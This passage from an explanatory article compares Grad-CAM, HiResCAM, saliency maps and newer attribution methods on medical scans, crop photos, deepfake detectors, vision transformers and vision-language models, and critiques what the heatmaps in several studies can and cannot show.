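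These are selected examples, but the paper also reports how much of the marked area lay in an organ where the abnormality can occur. It compares two versions of AxialNet, one trained with an extra term that penalised evidence from outside those organs.

| Share of the marked area in an allowed organ | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 20.1% | 20.7% |
| Training with the penalty | 21.4% | 27.6% |

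Measured with HiResCAM, the penalty increased the share by a third. Someone who used only Grad-CAM would have concluded that the penalty had almost no effect. Even with the penalty, nearly three quarters of the marked area was outside the allowed organs. The outlines of these organs came from automatic processing of the scans and their written reports, so errors in the outlines may explain some of the remaining mismatch.

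HiResCAM also revealed what looks like a real fault in the network trained without the penalty. Radiologists recognise atherosclerosis of the great vessels, the large arteries near the heart, by calcium deposits in the vessel. For an overweight patient, this network gave a probability of the disease 170% above average, but HiResCAM marked the fat in the body wall. Body fat is a risk factor for the disease, not a sign of it. For a thinner patient with obvious deposits, the same network gave a probability only 108% above average. The network trained with the penalty gave this patient a probability 157% above average, and its map was more focused on the vessel.

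The change in the map is weak confirmation, because the penalty directly discourages the network from using the body wall. The higher score for the thinner patient is more informative, but it comes from one person. *Explainable multiple abnormality classification of chest CT volumes* therefore says only that the network "may" have exploited body fat. Comparing scores across many thin and overweight patients with the same disease would test more directly whether it did.

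The study didn't include a saliency map, which would have avoided this error because it doesn't average gradients over a slice. But when Rao and colleagues tested grids of photographs, pixel gradients were spread almost evenly over relevant and irrelevant pictures, so a saliency map might not have clearly separated the lungs from the heart either.

### Wires and tubes on chest X-rays

*Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* used both kinds of map on X-rays from hospitals in Leeds, all of which an Xception network had correctly classified as showing COVID-19. Grad-CAM often marked the lower lungs and the edges of the heart. The map from the pixel gradients marked similar areas, but also fine details, including heart monitor wires, breathing tubes and writing on the X-ray.

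A wire is much thinner than a cell in the network's last grid. If Grad-CAM marks a cell that contains both a wire and lung tissue, a viewer will probably assume that the lung tissue mattered. The finer map raised the possibility that the network had learned to associate medical devices with COVID-19. Seriously ill patients are more likely to have such devices, so this would be an easy shortcut to learn.

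The paper says only that the bright wires "possibly" represent a shortcut. This caution is justified because wires and letters have sharp edges, and gradients can pick up edges even in a network with random weights. Painting out the wires and measuring the change in the score would be a stronger test.

Selvaraju and colleagues also wanted fine detail when they studied VGG-16's mistakes on ImageNet, so they used Guided Grad-CAM. They compared its pictures for the predicted class and the correct class, and concluded that many seemingly unreasonable predictions had reasonable explanations. But much of the detail in these pictures would remain if the network's weights were random, so researchers can use the pictures to form an explanation for a mistake but not to confirm it.

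### Heatmaps as reassurance

Other COVID-19 papers used Grad-CAM to argue that a network was working properly. *On the Use of Deep Learning for Imaging-Based COVID-19 Detection* shows maps that mark the lungs in four X-rays, and concludes that "we can be confident" that the network uses the relevant regions. *EpistoNet* calls it "obvious" from similar maps that its network focuses on lung opacities, the cloudy areas that COVID-19 can cause.

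Neither conclusion follows from the maps alone. The lungs fill much of a chest X-ray, so a large blob will often land on them whatever part of the image the network used. A coarse map also can't rule out that the network used a small marker or wire near the lung. And a map that marks the lungs doesn't necessarily mark the disease, as Khadka and colleagues' chest X-rays showed.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, found that recent networks for detecting COVID-19 in radiographs relied on confounding factors and failed in new hospitals. These factors included side markers, annotations and image borders, according to *Image Embeddings Extracted from CNNs Outperform Other Transfer Learning Approaches*. *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19* reports that the team also used generative networks,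 which produce artificial images, so the finding didn't depend on heatmaps alone.

This shows that high accuracy and a plausible explanation were not enough to rule out a shortcut at the time, though it doesn't prove that the two networks with reassuring maps were wrong. Testing at another hospital helps, but DeGrave and colleagues warn that even good results on outside data don't guarantee that a network relies on signs of the disease. The CT scans are a clearer case of a misleading heatmap, because a proof shows that Grad-CAM marked the wrong organ.

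### How recent applied papers test their maps

The 2026 applied papers discussed here still chose Grad-CAM, but they also tested it. They are too few to show how common such testing has become.

Mandal and colleagues photographed crops against a uniform background and worried that their network might rely on it, but Grad-CAM marked the leaves rather than the background. When they randomised the weights of the final layers, the maps became almost uniform, so the original pattern depended on training. Pixel-removal tests gave mixed deletion and insertion scores.

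The maps were less helpful in explaining the network's nine test errors. In seven, the network wrongly predicted flea beetle damage, which is a pattern of holes about a millimetre wide. Mandal and colleagues examined five of the errors and found that the maps for the correct and predicted classes highlighted the same leaf. They conclude that the network found the right place but confused the two conditions. The maps are too coarse to show whether the network responded to the holes, to other marks or to the whole leaf. A saliency map could at least have shown whether the score was sensitive to pixels at the holes.

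A simpler test, brightening the test images, exposed a larger fault. Accuracy fell by an average of 43 percentage points over five levels of brightness. Neither kind of heatmap would easily show this fault, because a change in overall lighting has no particular location in the image.

In *Does Federated Training Degrade Explainability?*, Shahid and Mehboob (2026) tested Grad-CAM on networks that detect deepfakes, videos with artificially altered faces. In federated training, several organisations train copies of a network on their own data, and a server averages the weights, so nobody has to share the videos. Shahid and Mehboob simulated five organisations and used a parameter α to control how similar their data were, where a low α means the data differ a lot.

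They removed the pixels that Grad-CAM ranked highest, in ten steps, and averaged the resulting drop in the probability of "fake". They also measured the overlap (intersection over union) between the brightest fifth of each map and the brightest fifth of the map from a network trained in the ordinary way on all the data.

| Training | Accuracy | Average drop in probability | Overlap with the ordinary network's map |
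|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.31% | 0.069 | – |
| Federated, α = 1.0 | 96.68% | 0.166 | 0.513 |
| Federated, α = 0.5 | 95.31% | 0.108 | 0.547 |
| Federated, α = 0.3 | 94.43% | 0.049 | 0.534 |
| Federated, α = 0.1 | 78.42% | −0.010 | 0.132 |

Shahid and Mehboob conclude that moderate differences between the organisations' data can improve the explanations and that extreme differences destroy them. But the drop in probability depends on the network as well as on the map. Some networks may give "fake" a lower probability whenever any part of the face is missing, which would produce a high score for any map. The comparison doesn't include removing parts in a random order, so it can't rule this out.

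The result for α = 0.1 has a similar problem. The drop varied far less between images than for the other networks, so removing pixels seems to have hardly affected this network's output. Five sixths of the original videos were fake. If the test images have the same proportions, always answering "fake" would be right 83% of the time, which is better than this network did. The network may have learned too little for any heatmap to explain. Its overlap of 0.132 is also close to the 0.11 expected from two unrelated maps.

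Their advice for practitioners is also more optimistic than their results. They write that explanations hold up at α = 0.3 and above, but at 0.3 the drop was smaller than for the ordinary network. They report a perfect rank correlation between α and the change in faithfulness, with p < 0.001, but with only four values of α, the expected order would occur by chance once in 24 times (p ≈ 0.04).

Shahid and Mehboob also randomised the weights of the ordinary network and found that its maps changed, but they didn't report this check for the federated networks. Grad-CAM limits what a forensic analyst can learn, because the last grid has only 7 × 7 cells. The map can mark the mouth but not a thin seam along its edge. A saliency map is fine enough to show such a seam, though gradients at any sharp edge could produce a similar line.

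### Vision transformers

We can compute both kinds of map for a vision transformer. A common version cuts a 224 × 224 photograph into 14 × 14 patches and turns each patch into a token, a list of 768 numbers. If we take the first number of every token and put it where its patch was in the photograph, we get a 14 × 14 grid. The other numbers give 767 more grids. We can then apply the usual Grad-CAM formula, using these grids as the feature maps.

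A Grad-CAM map is harder to interpret for a vision transformer than for a convolutional network. Attention lets every token draw on every other patch, so a bright cell may reflect evidence from the opposite corner of the image. Tokens can also contain negative values, unlike feature maps after a ReLU. A negative weight times a negative activation is positive, so Grad-CAM can highlight a cell where a feature is absent.

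The choice of layer matters too. Many vision transformers calculate the class score from an extra class token that doesn't belong to any image patch. After the last attention step, the patch tokens no longer affect this score. Their gradients there are zero, so the Grad-CAM map is blank and the user has to choose an earlier point. These differences may help explain why Grad-CAM did so badly on the two vision transformers in Khadka and colleagues' comparison.

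A saliency map needs no such choice, because the backward pass simply continues to the pixels. Each pixel enters the network through one patch. If $t_p$ is the gradient of the class score with respect to the initial token of patch $p$, and $E$ is the matrix that turns pixels into tokens, the gradient for the pixels of that patch is

$$g_p = E^{T} t_p$$

The matrix $E$ is the same for every patch, but $t_p$ can change abruptly from one patch to the next. The saliency map may therefore have visible seams along the patch borders, even where the photograph is smooth.

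Grad-ECLIP, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2024, adapts the activation map to CLIP, a network that scores how well a photograph matches a text. In an attention step, the class token receives a weighted sum of vectors $v_i$, one from each patch $i$. Grad-ECLIP takes the gradient of the matching score $S$ with respect to this sum, $o$, and computes

$$H_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\left( \lambda_i \sum_c \frac{\partial S}{\partial o_c}\, v_{ic} \right)$$

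where $c$ counts the entries of the vectors. The weight $\lambda_i$ measures how well patch $i$ matches the class token.

Grad-ECLIP has only one gradient vector here, so it doesn't have to average gradients over locations as Grad-CAM does. Using the network's attention weights for $\lambda_i$ would give a first-order estimate of each patch's contribution through this step. But CLIP's attention often concentrates on very few patches, so Grad-ECLIP uses a softer weight. This gives a fuller map, but its values no longer follow the network's calculation exactly.

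### Vision-language models

A vision-language model answers in words, so its heatmap is computed from the score or probability of an answer instead of a class score. Selvaraju and colleagues applied Grad-CAM this way to an early question-answering network. When the question was the colour of a fire hydrant, the map highlighted the red lower part for "red" and the yellow cap for "yellow". Such examples show that the map can change with the answer, but not that the network depends on the highlighted region.

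In current vision-language models, image tokens pass through a large language model along with the question. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* that gradients are unreliable in these models because the answer depends on both the image and the text. They tested LLaVA-CAM, a version of Grad-CAM for these models, on POPE and RePOPE, two sets of questions about whether an object appears in a photograph. They compared it with a greedy search, which repeatedly adds the image region that most improves a score based on the model's response.

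| Questions and model | LLaVA-CAM, insertion | LLaVA-CAM, deletion | Greedy search, insertion | Greedy search, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPE, Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.37 |
| POPE, LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.48 |
| RePOPE, Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.81 | 0.13 |
| RePOPE, LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.77 | 0.16 |

If both tests use the same fill, ranking the regions at random should give equal insertion and deletion areas on average, because deleting regions in a random order is the same as inserting them in reverse. A better ranking gives a higher insertion area and a lower deletion area. LLaVA-CAM's two areas differ by less than 0.02 in every row, so by this measure it ranked the regions about as well as chance.

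The search has an advantage because it optimises almost the same quantity that the test measures, but that can't explain why LLaVA-CAM did no better than a random order should. The search is also slow, at about 4,000 forward passes per image.

Gu and colleagues also tried to correct wrong answers by showing the model only selected image regions. With LLaVA-CAM, they corrected 188 of 270 wrong answers from Qwen2.5-VL-3B, but they tried many cut-offs along its ranking for each image. With that many attempts, a random ranking might also succeed often. Their own method, TRACE, searches directly for a small set of regions and corrected 255 answers with one attempt each.

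Gu and colleagues report that, for image classification with CLIP, search methods did much better than methods that don't search, including the plain saliency map and Grad-ECLIP. The same caution about optimising the test measure applies. But when someone needs to know which regions are enough to produce an answer, running the model on those regions tests this directly, while either kind of gradient map only estimates it.
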